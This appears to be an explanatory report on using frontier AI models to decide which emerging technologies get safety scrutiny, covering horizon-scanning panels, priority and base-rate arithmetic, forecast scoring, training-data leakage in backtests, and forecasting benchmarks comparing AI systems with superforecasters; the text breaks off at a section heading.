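# Using frontier AI models to decide which new technologies get safety scrutiny

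## What technology triage is and what a model would have to do

Technology triage means choosing which new technologies get scarce safety scrutiny first, and which get none for now. The word "triage" comes from emergency medicine, where staff who cannot treat everyone at once decide whom to treat first. Regulators, research funders and safety researchers can likewise examine only a few of the technologies that appear each year, and most of the rest go ahead unexamined. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, can read papers, patents and grant proposals much faster than any committee, so an overstretched office might let a model make the choice or advise on it. Whether it should depends on how good the models are at the job, which is hard to measure.

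AI is probably making the shortage worse. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about a quarter said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages of research, such as physical experiments. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, cautioned that the scientists came from online panels, which may over-represent frequent users of AI. An untested hypothesis is also a long way from a technology, let alone a dangerous one, so the survey indicates only the direction of change, which is that many scientists are getting ideas faster than they can check them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) makes the same point about policy and puts the validation of AI-generated ideas at the top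 of the questions facing policymakers and science funders.

### Horizon scanning

The established practice closest to triage is horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later. Scanners search widely, filter out irrelevant items, rank the rest by priority and assess the top items in depth. *Models of integrated care for older people with frailty*, a review that follows the EuroScan network's method, adds a last stage in which scanners circulate and update the results.

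*Horizon scanning at EMA* (Dias Correia, Cordo’ et al., 2026) describes from the inside how the European Medicines Agency runs a scan of this kind. Staff screen scientific literature, funding calls and official reports every day for anything likely to affect medicines over the next 3 to 10 years. Once a year they consult experts and pick the topics that deserve a long analysis. In two years, this produced in-depth reports on five subjects, including nanotechnology-based medicines and engineered living materials. Safety triage has a narrower scope than most horizon scans. When the agency judges relevance, it weighs unmet medical need and novelty as well as possible public health risks, so a topic can reach the top because it is promising.

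Many scans leave the prioritising to a panel that uses the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates and revise them over several rounds after seeing a summary of the others' answers and reasons. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, describe the variant that conservation scientists use. About 25 experts read widely for some months, and each anonymously submits two to five issues that seem novel, plausible and potentially important. Everyone scores every issue. The facilitator then circulates a shortlist about twice as long as the final list and asks each participant to investigate about five of the items, usually outside their own field, in the hope that outsiders bring fewer preconceptions. The participants meet, discuss each item without knowing who proposed it, and score the items again individually before publishing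 the top 15.

Scans generally keep around 10 to 30% of the items put forward. Their selection process is often hard to reconstruct because the field has no standard guidance on reporting how scanners identify, select and prioritise items, as *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* points out for health technologies. A model that took over part of the work would replace a procedure that people have documented unevenly and seldom evaluated.

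### The Collingridge dilemma

Scanners look early because of a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in 1980. While a technology is young, society can still steer it, but too little is known about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are clear, the technology has users, investors and defenders. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his statement that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

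Asbestos is the usual example. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* begins with Lucy Deane, a UK factory inspector who reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. The British government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998, and the European Union followed a year later.

The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, argues that regulators have done well where a new technology causes harm through a familiar mechanism, such as combustion fumes or a toxic material left as waste. They can then understand the risk before they fully understand the technology. They have done worse with newly discovered mechanisms, with risks that depend heavily on how people and governments respond, and with broad capabilities that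 nobody can define well. Familiar mechanisms are probably easier for a language model too, since much of the work is matching a new technology to knowledge already in the training text. A model that does well on these cases may not do well on the harder ones.

Collingridge put much of his trust in remedies that do not require anyone to predict which technology will go wrong. Genus and Stirling list his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open and preferring technologies whose mistakes people can correct. An office could still follow this advice if it decided it could not trust early predictions from either experts or models.

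### Three tasks and a priority formula

Triage consists of three tasks, and a model may be good at one and bad at another. The model has to find candidate hazards, meaning ways a technology could cause serious harm by accident, misuse or side effect. It has to estimate how likely and how severe each hazard is. And it has to rank technologies against each other, because the office can scrutinize only a few. Skill in estimating or ranking can't make up for a hazard the search missed, and a model that compiles an excellent list of hazards might still assign them absurd probabilities. The available studies mostly test one of these abilities at a time, and success at finding hazards is only weak evidence that a model can rank technologies well.

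A simple formula shows how the pieces fit together. The value of scrutinising a technology early is

V = p × L × a − c

where

- p is the probability that the technology causes the harm within some stated period if nobody scrutinises it early;
- L is the loss if the harm occurs, in money, lives or some other common unit;
- a is the share of that loss, between 0 and 1, that early scrutiny would avert;
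- c is the cost of the scrutiny, in the same unit as L.

For a technology with several separate hazards, V is the sum of p × L × a over the hazards, minus the cost. Technologies with the highest V are reviewed first. If reviews differ a lot in cost and the budget is fixed, ranking by p × L × a divided by c is better because it gives the most averted loss per unit spent.

Suppose two technologies each cost $1 million to review. Technology A has a 20% chance of causing a loss of $500 million, and scrutiny would avert a tenth of it, so V is $9 million. Technology B has a 1% chance of causing a loss of $20 billion, and scrutiny would avert three tenths of it, so V is $59 million. B goes first although its harm is twenty times less likely. But if B's true probability is 0.1%, its V falls to $5 million and A goes first. Ranking them correctly therefore requires the assessor to distinguish a 1%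 chance from a 0.1% chance, which is hard for anyone to do.

A model's errors are more dangerous when they are uneven, for instance when it inflates the risk of whatever the newspapers are discussing, because they can put the technologies in the wrong order. A model that overstates every probability tenfold will rate too many technologies as worth a review, but it will still rank them correctly if the reviews cost the same.

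The factor a is easy to forget. Asbestos gives a rough idea of its size. *The Precautionary Principle*, from the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, quotes a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared some 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030, or about 65%. But the estimate is for a ban, and scrutiny only sometimes leads to one. If early scrutiny had had a one-in-four chance of producing the 1965 ban, and no other effect, a would have been about 0.16. In these terms, Collingridge's dilemma is that a is large early on, when p and L are guesswork, but has shrunk by the time they are well known.

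L also depends on a value judgement, since someone must decide how to weigh a death against a ruined fishery. Wintle and colleagues recommend that scanners judge issues by less subjective criteria, such as likelihood, and leave importance to a separate exercise that is openly about values. This separation also helps when testing a model, because outcomes can show that its probabilities were poor but can't settle value judgements.

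### What a flag is worth when hazards are rare

Suppose that 1,000 new technologies appear and 10 of them are hazardous. A triage system has a sensitivity of 0.8, meaning it flags 80% of the hazardous ones, and a specificity of 0.9, meaning it leaves 90% of the harmless ones unflagged. It flags 8 of the 10 hazardous technologies and 99 of the 990 harmless ones, so only 8 of its 107 flags, or about 7.5%, are correct.

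The cause is the base rate, the share of technologies that are hazardous in the first place, here 1%. With b for the base rate, s for sensitivity and t for specificity, the share of flags that are right is

s × b / (s × b + (1 − t) × (1 − b))

When b is small, false flags from the much larger harmless group outnumber the right ones. Perfect sensitivity would barely help, since only 10 of 109 flags, or 9%, would be right. Raising specificity to 0.99 would cut the false flags to about 10 and make nearly 45% of the flags right. Nobody knows the real base rate for new technologies, which depends on how much harm counts as serious. If it were one in a thousand, fewer than 1% of the original system's flags would be right.

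A flag that is right 7.5% of the time would be indefensible as a verdict on a technology, but it is quite useful as a first filter, since about a ninth of the technologies are flagged and they include four fifths of the hazardous ones. An office with time for 20 reviews would expect to catch 0.2 hazardous technologies by drawing at random from the full 1,000 and 1.5 by drawing at random from the flagged group. To do better, it would need a ranking within that group. The system also misses 2 hazardous technologies among the 893 it doesn't flag, and an official may be tempted to treat all 893 as cleared.

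### Scoring probabilities

When a model gives probabilities instead of flags, researchers usually report its calibration and its Brier score. A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events it gives a 70% probability happen. The Brier score is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens, since (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

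Neither calibration nor the Brier score works well for rare harms. In the example of 1,000 technologies, a forecaster who gives each one a 1% chance of being hazardous is perfectly calibrated and has an excellent Brier score of 0.0099, but is useless for triage. If the system described above gives the correct probability for each group, 7.5% for the flagged technologies and 0.2% for the others, it scores 0.0094. The difference between these two forecasters would matter a great deal to an office, but their Brier scores are nearly the same. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that Brier scores over-emphasise questions with a high base rate and that calibration can penalise useful forecasts. A good average on a forecasting benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well a model judges the technologies that matter most here.

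### Why nearly all the evidence is indirect

Harm can be slow to appear, which makes it impractical to test a model by having it rank this year's technologies and waiting to see which ones do harm. A century passed between Deane's report and the British ban, and a model released this year will be obsolete long before anyone could check its ranking. Researchers use substitutes, such as questions that resolve within months or comparisons with lists that experts have drawn up.

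Waiting would not be enough anyway, because scrutiny changes the outcome. Suppose that in the example above, scrutiny of the 8 correctly flagged technologies prevents the harm in 5 cases. The historical record will then show 3 hits among 107 flags, or 2.8%, so the triage will look less accurate because the scrutiny worked. Neglect distorts the record in the opposite direction, since harm that nobody looks for may never be recorded. In 1906 a doctor named Montague Murray told a British committee about an asbestos worker who had said that nine fellow workers were dead. Nobody checked the claim or examined the survivors. The European Environment Agency counts Murray's reasoning as an early example of the common fallacy of treating an absence of evidence of harm as evidence that there is no harm.

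The remaining option is to test models on past technologies, whose outcomes are known. But a model's training text also contains those outcomes. If a current model were asked to rate asbestos as if it were 1906, a high rating would not be evidence of foresight.

Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not solve this. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave 477 forecasting questions to nine models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all since superseded. Some questions had resolved before every model's knowledge cutoff (the date after which its training data contain little or nothing) and the others after. The models did much better on the first group, and an instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed just 48% of the gap. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections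 and wars leave so much text behind. The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned a forbidden fact, so reading it would not have revealed the problem. One comparison suggests that the gap did not arise simply because the post-cutoff questions were harder. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data reached further, scored 0.136 on questions from late 2024, while GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 on the same questions (lower is better), although the two did about equally well on questions that neither could have seen.

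Even a faint memory of the outcome distorts a forecast's score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat leaked knowledge as moving the forecast a fraction w of the way from what it would have been without the leak to the true outcome. The remaining error is 1 − w of the original, and the Brier score squares it, so the leak removes a share w × (2 − w) of the score the model would otherwise have received. For example, suppose a model without the leak would have given a probability of 0.2 to something that did happen, for a score of 0.64. If w is one half, the forecast moves to 0.6 and the score falls to 0.16, which is three quarters of the benefit of knowing the answer. By this account, leakage inflates apparent accuracy most when the outcome surprised people at the time and the training text covers it densely, as is the case with famous technological disasters.

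A tester also cannot rely on the standard check, which compares scores before and after a model's cutoff. Zhang and Stadie scored five flagship models only on questions that had resolved after their cutoffs, and four of the five still did better on the older questions, as a model with leaked answers would. Those four had probably learned more, legitimately, about the period close to the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie do not reject tests on past events, but they want an outside reference, such as a second model that cannot have seen the answers. With suitable references, they found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that the standard check would have made suspect.

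The choice of test cases can also reveal what happened later. Paleka and colleagues observe that a search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. A tester who picks old technologies for a model to rate can introduce the same bias, because the ones that come to mind are mostly the ones that went wrong. A fair test needs to include the harmless technologies that most people have forgotten, which are the majority, in roughly their true proportion.

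For asbestos, a reference model would have to know nothing about most of the twentieth century. A few such models now exist. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), talkie's makers avoided using modern AI tools to read the scanned pages, because these tools can insert present-day facts into old documents. Such models also need to be tested for knowledge of later events. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, in which recalling an event from after the cutoff counts as a leak. Failing to recall later events is reassuring only if the model can recall earlier ones.

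These models are the cleanest way to avoid the known-answer problem, but they are small and know no modern science, so poor performance by one of them would be weak evidence about a frontier model. Someone would also still have to decide what the right answer was. *Too little too late*, a history of Britain's 1931 asbestos regulations, argues that there was no compelling medical evidence against asbestos until the late 1920s, and that the early warnings look decisive only in hindsight. If so, a model that ranked asbestos halfway down the list based on the evidence of 1906 might have been right.

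## How well human panels have spotted emerging hazards

Offices that do not use a model normally ask a panel of experts, so the panels' record is the standard a model has to meet. Conservation, health care and biosecurity have used panels for decades, but few people have checked whether the panels were right.

### A scan from start to finish

In *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues describe in unusual detail one run of the Delphi-style method introduced above. A panel of 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers looked for little-known issues that might affect biodiversity in the next 5 to 10 years, partly by asking other people by email, on social media and in conversation. The organisers estimate that the panel consulted about 700 people, more than a tenth of them from outside Europe, the US, Canada, Australia, New Zealand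 and Japan.

This produced 96 issues. The organisers removed six about current shifts in funding and merged some duplicates, which left 88. Each panellist privately scored all 88 from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and potential impact. The organisers circulated the list in three different orders so that scoring fatigue wouldn't always affect the same issues. They turned the scores into ranks and drew up a shortlist, replacing one issue that raised ethical concerns and another that an earlier scan had covered. They also treated an issue as too well known if more than 55% of the panel had heard of it. Three issues exceeded that threshold, but panellists could argue for keeping a well-known or low-ranked issue, and one was kept this way. The final shortlist had 35 issues.

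After the usual individual research, the panel met in September 2025 to debate the 35 issues and score them again, with 23 members attending in person and three online. The published list contains the 15 issues with the highest median ranks.

The list includes the plastic fibre-optic cables that military drones leave across the countryside, and mirror life (hypothetical cells built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise). It also includes drying soils and declining seaweed, which are not technologies, and small machine-learning models for cheap sensors, which are listed mainly because they could help people monitor wildlife. The conservation scans are therefore only a rough guide to how well a panel would choose technologies for safety scrutiny.

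The list also has 15 places every year. According to *A horizon scan of global biological conservation issues for 2024*, that year's 31 panellists also started with 96 issues, discussed 37 and chose 15. A panel with a fixed quota cannot flag more hazards in a year when there are more of them. The rule against well-known issues would suit a safety office even less. Wintle and colleagues report from experience that panellists gravitate towards familiar topics, which is why the rule exists, but a well-known hazard may still be unexamined.

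While preparing for the 2026 workshop, the organisers realised that panellists or their contacts had used generative AI to prepare two of the issues. They gave both extra scrutiny at the workshop, and neither made the final 15. Two issues picked at random from the shortlist would have had about a one-in-three chance of both being left out, so their exclusion is hardly evidence against proposals written by models.

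### What became of the flagged issues

In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) reassessed the 15 issues from the first conservation scan, held in 2009. Five, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors to collect environmental data, appeared to have had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects and three had not emerged. So 11 of the 15 (73%) had moderate or widespread effects.

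The reviewers wrote a short review of each topic, tracked how often scientific papers and news stories mentioned it before and after 2009, and used a Delphi-style process to score how much its importance had changed. The best evidence of foresight comes from a survey of conservation organisations that Wintle and colleagues describe. The panel was well ahead of its own profession on two topics, since in 2010, 77% of those asked had not heard of microplastics as an issue and 54% had not heard of synthetic meat.

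The 73% figure reflects prominence and effects of any kind, not the share of hazard warnings that proved correct. Synthetic meat, for example, may turn out to be good for wildlife. Some of the people who ran the scan also judged its results. More seriously, the review covered only the issues the panel had chosen. If 11 out of every 15 rejected issues had grown just as much, the panel's selection would have added nothing. The review also did not count important issues that the scan had missed. Wintle and colleagues, whose chapter shares an author with the review, say that such evaluations have "rarely been attempted" and that someone still needs to study the misses.

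The 2026 scan also revisits six issues from 2016, more briefly and without scoring them. One was that melting sea ice could open the central Arctic Ocean to unregulated fishing. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 prevents this for at least 16 years. A scorer could count the warning as a hit, because governments thought the danger serious enough for a treaty, or as a false alarm, because the fishing never happened. Sutherland and colleagues accept that nobody can determine whether a scan changed what happened to an issue. The environmental news outlet Mongabay describes the scan's purpose as preparedness rather than accuracy. That is a fair aim for a list meant to broaden people's reading, but an office that can do only 20 reviews a year also needs accuracy.

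### The accuracy of health-technology scanning

Health services scan for new drugs and devices so that they can plan for them, and researchers have measured how accurate this scanning is. In *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004) evaluated the predictions of the UK's National Horizon Scanning Centre as they would a diagnostic test. The centre had predicted which technologies would have an impact, and experts judged the actual impact three to five years later. The centre's sensitivity was 71% and its specificity 73%. Only 14% of the technologies it flagged had an impact, compared with 2% of those it did not flag.

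The sample must have been small, because the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 36% to 92%. The published percentages and intervals fit a sample of 122 technologies in which the centre flagged 5 of the 7 that mattered and 31 of the other 115, though these counts are inferred. Of the technologies the centre didn't flag, 98% turned out not to matter, but a centre that never flagged anything would have been right about 94% of all the technologies. The flags were still informative, since a flagged technology was about 2.4 times as likely to matter as an average one. The invented triage system, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, did about three times as well on this measure. If only 1% of technologies mattered, fewer than 3% of the centre's flags would be right.

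Simpson and colleagues considered this level of accuracy acceptable, with two caveats. Early warning is partly meant to control how a technology spreads, so here too a correct warning can look like a false alarm, and expert opinion is an imperfect measure of what happened. The study is also a limited guide to safety triage, because a technology can have a large impact on a health service without harming anyone, and because a study of the centre's predictions can't reveal technologies the centre never noticed.

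More recent evaluations have mostly measured something easier, namely whether the technologies identified were later assessed. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) examined a Spanish programme that identified 338 emerging technologies between 2016 and 2023. In a preliminary analysis of those from its main sources, 31% later received a full assessment, and the programme had identified all of these three years earlier. The warnings therefore came in time to be useful, but a scan can itself prompt an assessment. *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment* (Khan, Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues, 2023) likewise followed English scanning briefings through to national appraisal.

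Singapore's scanners identified 1,703 medical technologies from 2020 to 2023 and evaluated 20 in depth. Ng, Ju and colleagues (2025) found in *PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons* that 70% of the 20 belonged to fields on a Canadian agency's list of top trends. This agreement could mean that both agencies were right or that both were following the same fashions. The comparison leaves out the other 1,683 technologies, which would be more informative than the 20.

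### False alarms in regulation

To test critics' common claim that precautionary regulation produces a stream of false alarms, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 alleged examples from the literature and interviews with experts. Four qualified as false positives, meaning that regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose it. Hansen and Tickner give a verdict on each of the 88 in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's series on early warnings.

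| Verdict | Cases | Reason for the verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence of both a hazard and exposure to it | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Uncertain or disputed evidence | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No regulator acted | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | The activity carries other risks | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Acting against one risk creates another | Nitrites in cured meat |
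| False positive | 4 | Regulators acted and the risk was absent | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, the hazards that regulators failed to act on. Their counts don't support this comparison, because they did not count false negatives. The figure of 4 out of 88 is also not a false-alarm rate, which would require a count of all the precautionary measures that regulators took. The 88 are the cases that critics chose to write about. The fact that so few of them held up weakens the critics' case, but false alarms too obscure to attract a critic would not be on the list.

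The standard of proof also favours a low count of false positives, because a case needs strong evidence of safety to qualify and such evidence is scarce. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that the criteria can label even a nonexistent risk as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious upper-bound assumptions as true values, or ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they are confident that genuine false positives would remain few.

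Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm is too narrow for triage. A triage system raises a false alarm whenever it flags something harmless, whether or not anyone then regulates it. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism would count, but Hansen and Tickner exclude it because no health agency restricted the vaccine. If all the unregulated and unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 47. Two of the four they accept, swine flu and a maize disease called Southern corn leaf blight, aren't technologies.

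The 1976 swine flu vaccination programme shows how a panel of experts can go wrong. In January of that year, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The outbreak fitted several theories of the time about when pandemics recur. A member of the government's vaccine advisory committee suggested making a vaccine and stockpiling it until the danger was clearer, but according to the minutes the committee never really discussed the idea. President Ford then consulted experts, who voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, and officials suspended the programme over a rare neurological disease after about 40 million people had received the vaccine. By mid-December, 107 cases of the disease and six deaths had been reported.

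Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew at the time. The harm came from acting on the alarm at full scale. If a flag leads only to a review, a false flag wastes only the effort of that review.

### A biosecurity forecast that events overtook

Conservation panels score issues without saying how probable they are. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for probabilities from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people selected for unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave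 similar answers.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper on the same study, reports that the median respondent expected AI to do this well after 2030. By April 2025, months after the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the virologists. The institute thinks models had probably also reached another capability the survey asked about, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

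The respondents were wrong by at least five years about a development in or close to their own field. Biologists may not follow AI closely, but the superforecasters also didn't expect the development until about 2030.

An error about timing also distorts the estimate of risk. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if the capability arrives, can give the capability at most a one-in-five chance of arriving in time, because 0.2 × 1.5% is already 0.3%. Group medians don't have to be consistent in this way. Still, the experts' own answers implied that the risk was about five times their headline figure once the capability had arrived, and an error that large can easily change which technology gets scrutiny first. The 1.5% may itself have been too high, if the virology test was a poorer sign of danger than the experts assumed.

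The risk estimates are almost impossible to check. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence for the lower figure.

The experts were more hopeful about prevention. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if, in the same scenario, AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. This reduction would make *a* in the priority formula about two thirds, provided that scrutiny led to those measures.

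### The counts that are missing

Nobody has published the counts needed to calculate the sensitivity and specificity of a panel that looks for dangerous technologies. Simpson and colleagues come closest, reporting 71% sensitivity and 73% specificity, but for predicting impact on a health service. Collections of past failures include missed hazards such as asbestos, but they can't be used to calculate how often panels fail.

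Some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. The conservation organisers could track the 70 or so issues that their panel rejects each year, as well as the 15 it chooses. This would show how well the panel selects issues but not how well it finds them, because the list omits hazards that nobody submitted. Panels could also make predictions that others can score. Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, which draws on 21 experts, predicts, for example, that automated systems which design, test and refine proteins in a continuous loop will "likely" emerge within 6 to 18 months. Nobody can give this prediction a Brier score, because it lacks a probability and a definition of success.

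Little data exists today for comparing a model with human panels. If the National Horizon Scanning Centre's sample did contain seven technologies that mattered, a model that caught all seven would catch only two more than the centre did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

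## Forecasting benchmarks: accuracy, calibration and rare extremes

Forecasting tournaments keep a scored record of predictions, which horizon-scanning panels lack. Each forecast is a probability, each question comes with a rule for deciding the answer, and the organisers score people and models with the same formula. The questions concern future events, so models can't already know the answers. Several benchmarks work this way, including Prophet Arena, but ForecastBench and FutureEval are the most useful here because they compare AI systems with highly skilled human forecasters. On both, the best AI systems performed about as well as these forecasters in 2026. Few of the questions concern dangerous technologies, so the relevance of these results to triage depends on how well this skill would carry over.

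### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the biosecurity survey described above, also runs ForecastBench. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) explains the design. Every two weeks, entrants receive 500 yes/no questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from public data series. For example, one asked whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its recent average. The other half are market questions, taken from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where many people bet on or estimate the answers. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. The two kinds count equally towards the overall score.

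Developers can enter any system on the main leaderboard, including one that searches the web or combines several models. For each market question, they also receive the platform's price from about ten days before the forecasts are due. A price of 0.36 means the crowd puts the chance at 36%.

Entrants join at different times and answer different questions, so a plain Brier score would favour whoever happened to get the easy ones. ForecastBench therefore subtracts a measure of each question's difficulty. For a market question, this is the market's own squared error:

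adjusted score = (f − y)² − (m − y)²

where f is the entrant's forecast, m is the market price on the day forecasts were due, and y is the outcome, 1 or 0. A negative score means the entrant beat the market. If the market price was 0.7, the entrant said 0.6 and the event did not happen, the adjusted score is 0.36 − 0.49 = −0.13. Dataset questions have no price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty from everyone's results, allowing for how good each forecaster is.

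### Level with superforecasters

In October 2025 the superforecasters were still more accurate than the models, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and 0.131 for the older GPT-4. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend and expected models to catch up in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

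It happened a few months sooner than that central estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These values do not prove that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters, because a test with too few questions could also miss a real difference.

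On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before. The institute considers market questions the better test in some ways, because they often call for judgement about novel, one-off events. Dataset questions suit models well because they mostly require looking up data and establishing base rates. On a preliminary leaderboard that uses only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

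Cassi's entry does more than prompt a chatbot with each question. It breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters the results for relevance. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

The comparison's main weakness is the age of the human forecasts. According to *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions on 21 July 2024. Only 57 of the market questions in that set had resolved by August 2026, and these make up half of the superforecasters' overall score. The AI entrants answered entirely different questions. The comparison therefore depends on the difficulty adjustment, and the institute accepts that it becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but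 does not appear to have published results by early December.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, made the same complaint more forcefully in *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July announcement. It added that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and updated their forecasts very little. They normally discuss questions in teams and keep revising their forecasts, and earlier research found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its point about teamwork is reasonable, because an office that hired superforecasters would hire a team.

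Comparing published scores across dates can also be misleading. Since March 2026, ForecastBench has converted its scores to an index on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that in April the superforecasters led on market questions, 80.3 to 75.8. By August they trailed Cassi's system, 75.6 to 76.6. Dominus shows that the superforecasters' adjusted score had not changed. Their index fell 4.7 points because the conversion depends on the whole pool of questions, which had become harder.

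### Professionals against bots

FutureEval avoids the problem of old human forecasts by collecting new ones each season. Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs it, recruits ten professional forecasters to answer some of the questions it gives to AI forecasting systems, or bots. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus then forms a team from the ten bots that did best on the other questions and combines their forecasts, using the median for yes/no questions. A head-to-head score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

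The bots at first lost clearly to the professionals. In the second quarter of 2025 their score was −20.03, and Metaculus put the probability of so large a gap arising by chance at 0.00001. In spring 2026 their score was −1.25 over 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a score of −0.26 for that summer. The p-value for the summer gap was 0.935, so it was far too small to show that the professionals were really ahead.

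The professionals did better against the bots in the individual rankings than in the team comparison. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Metaculus cautions that luck plays a larger part in a ranking of hundreds of individuals than in a comparison of two teams. The bots also seem to gain from being combined. In spring, the best bot would have scored −4.51 on its own, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

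A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, much worse than the top ten. An office that took the median forecast of every available model could therefore do worse than one that used a few good systems, whether or not different models make the same mistakes.

The best bots are also specialised products. Metaculus enters its own simpler bots, which receive a news summary and a fixed prompt with a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. None of these reached the top ten in spring 2026, and only one, which used GPT-5.1, reached the top 20. In the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public, a simple bot based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd against 1,130 people. This result is less impressive than it looks, because only 54 of those people answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd among them, according to the Metaculus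 review *AI forecasting in 2026*.

Specialised systems were doing much better by the summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Summer Cup in August. De Neufville had written a year earlier that models could not compete with the best people, but now works with a company that makes one of these systems. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised ones. If so, an office could soon have a forecaster of this quality without buying a specialised system, at least for the kinds of questions used in tournaments.

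### Copying the market

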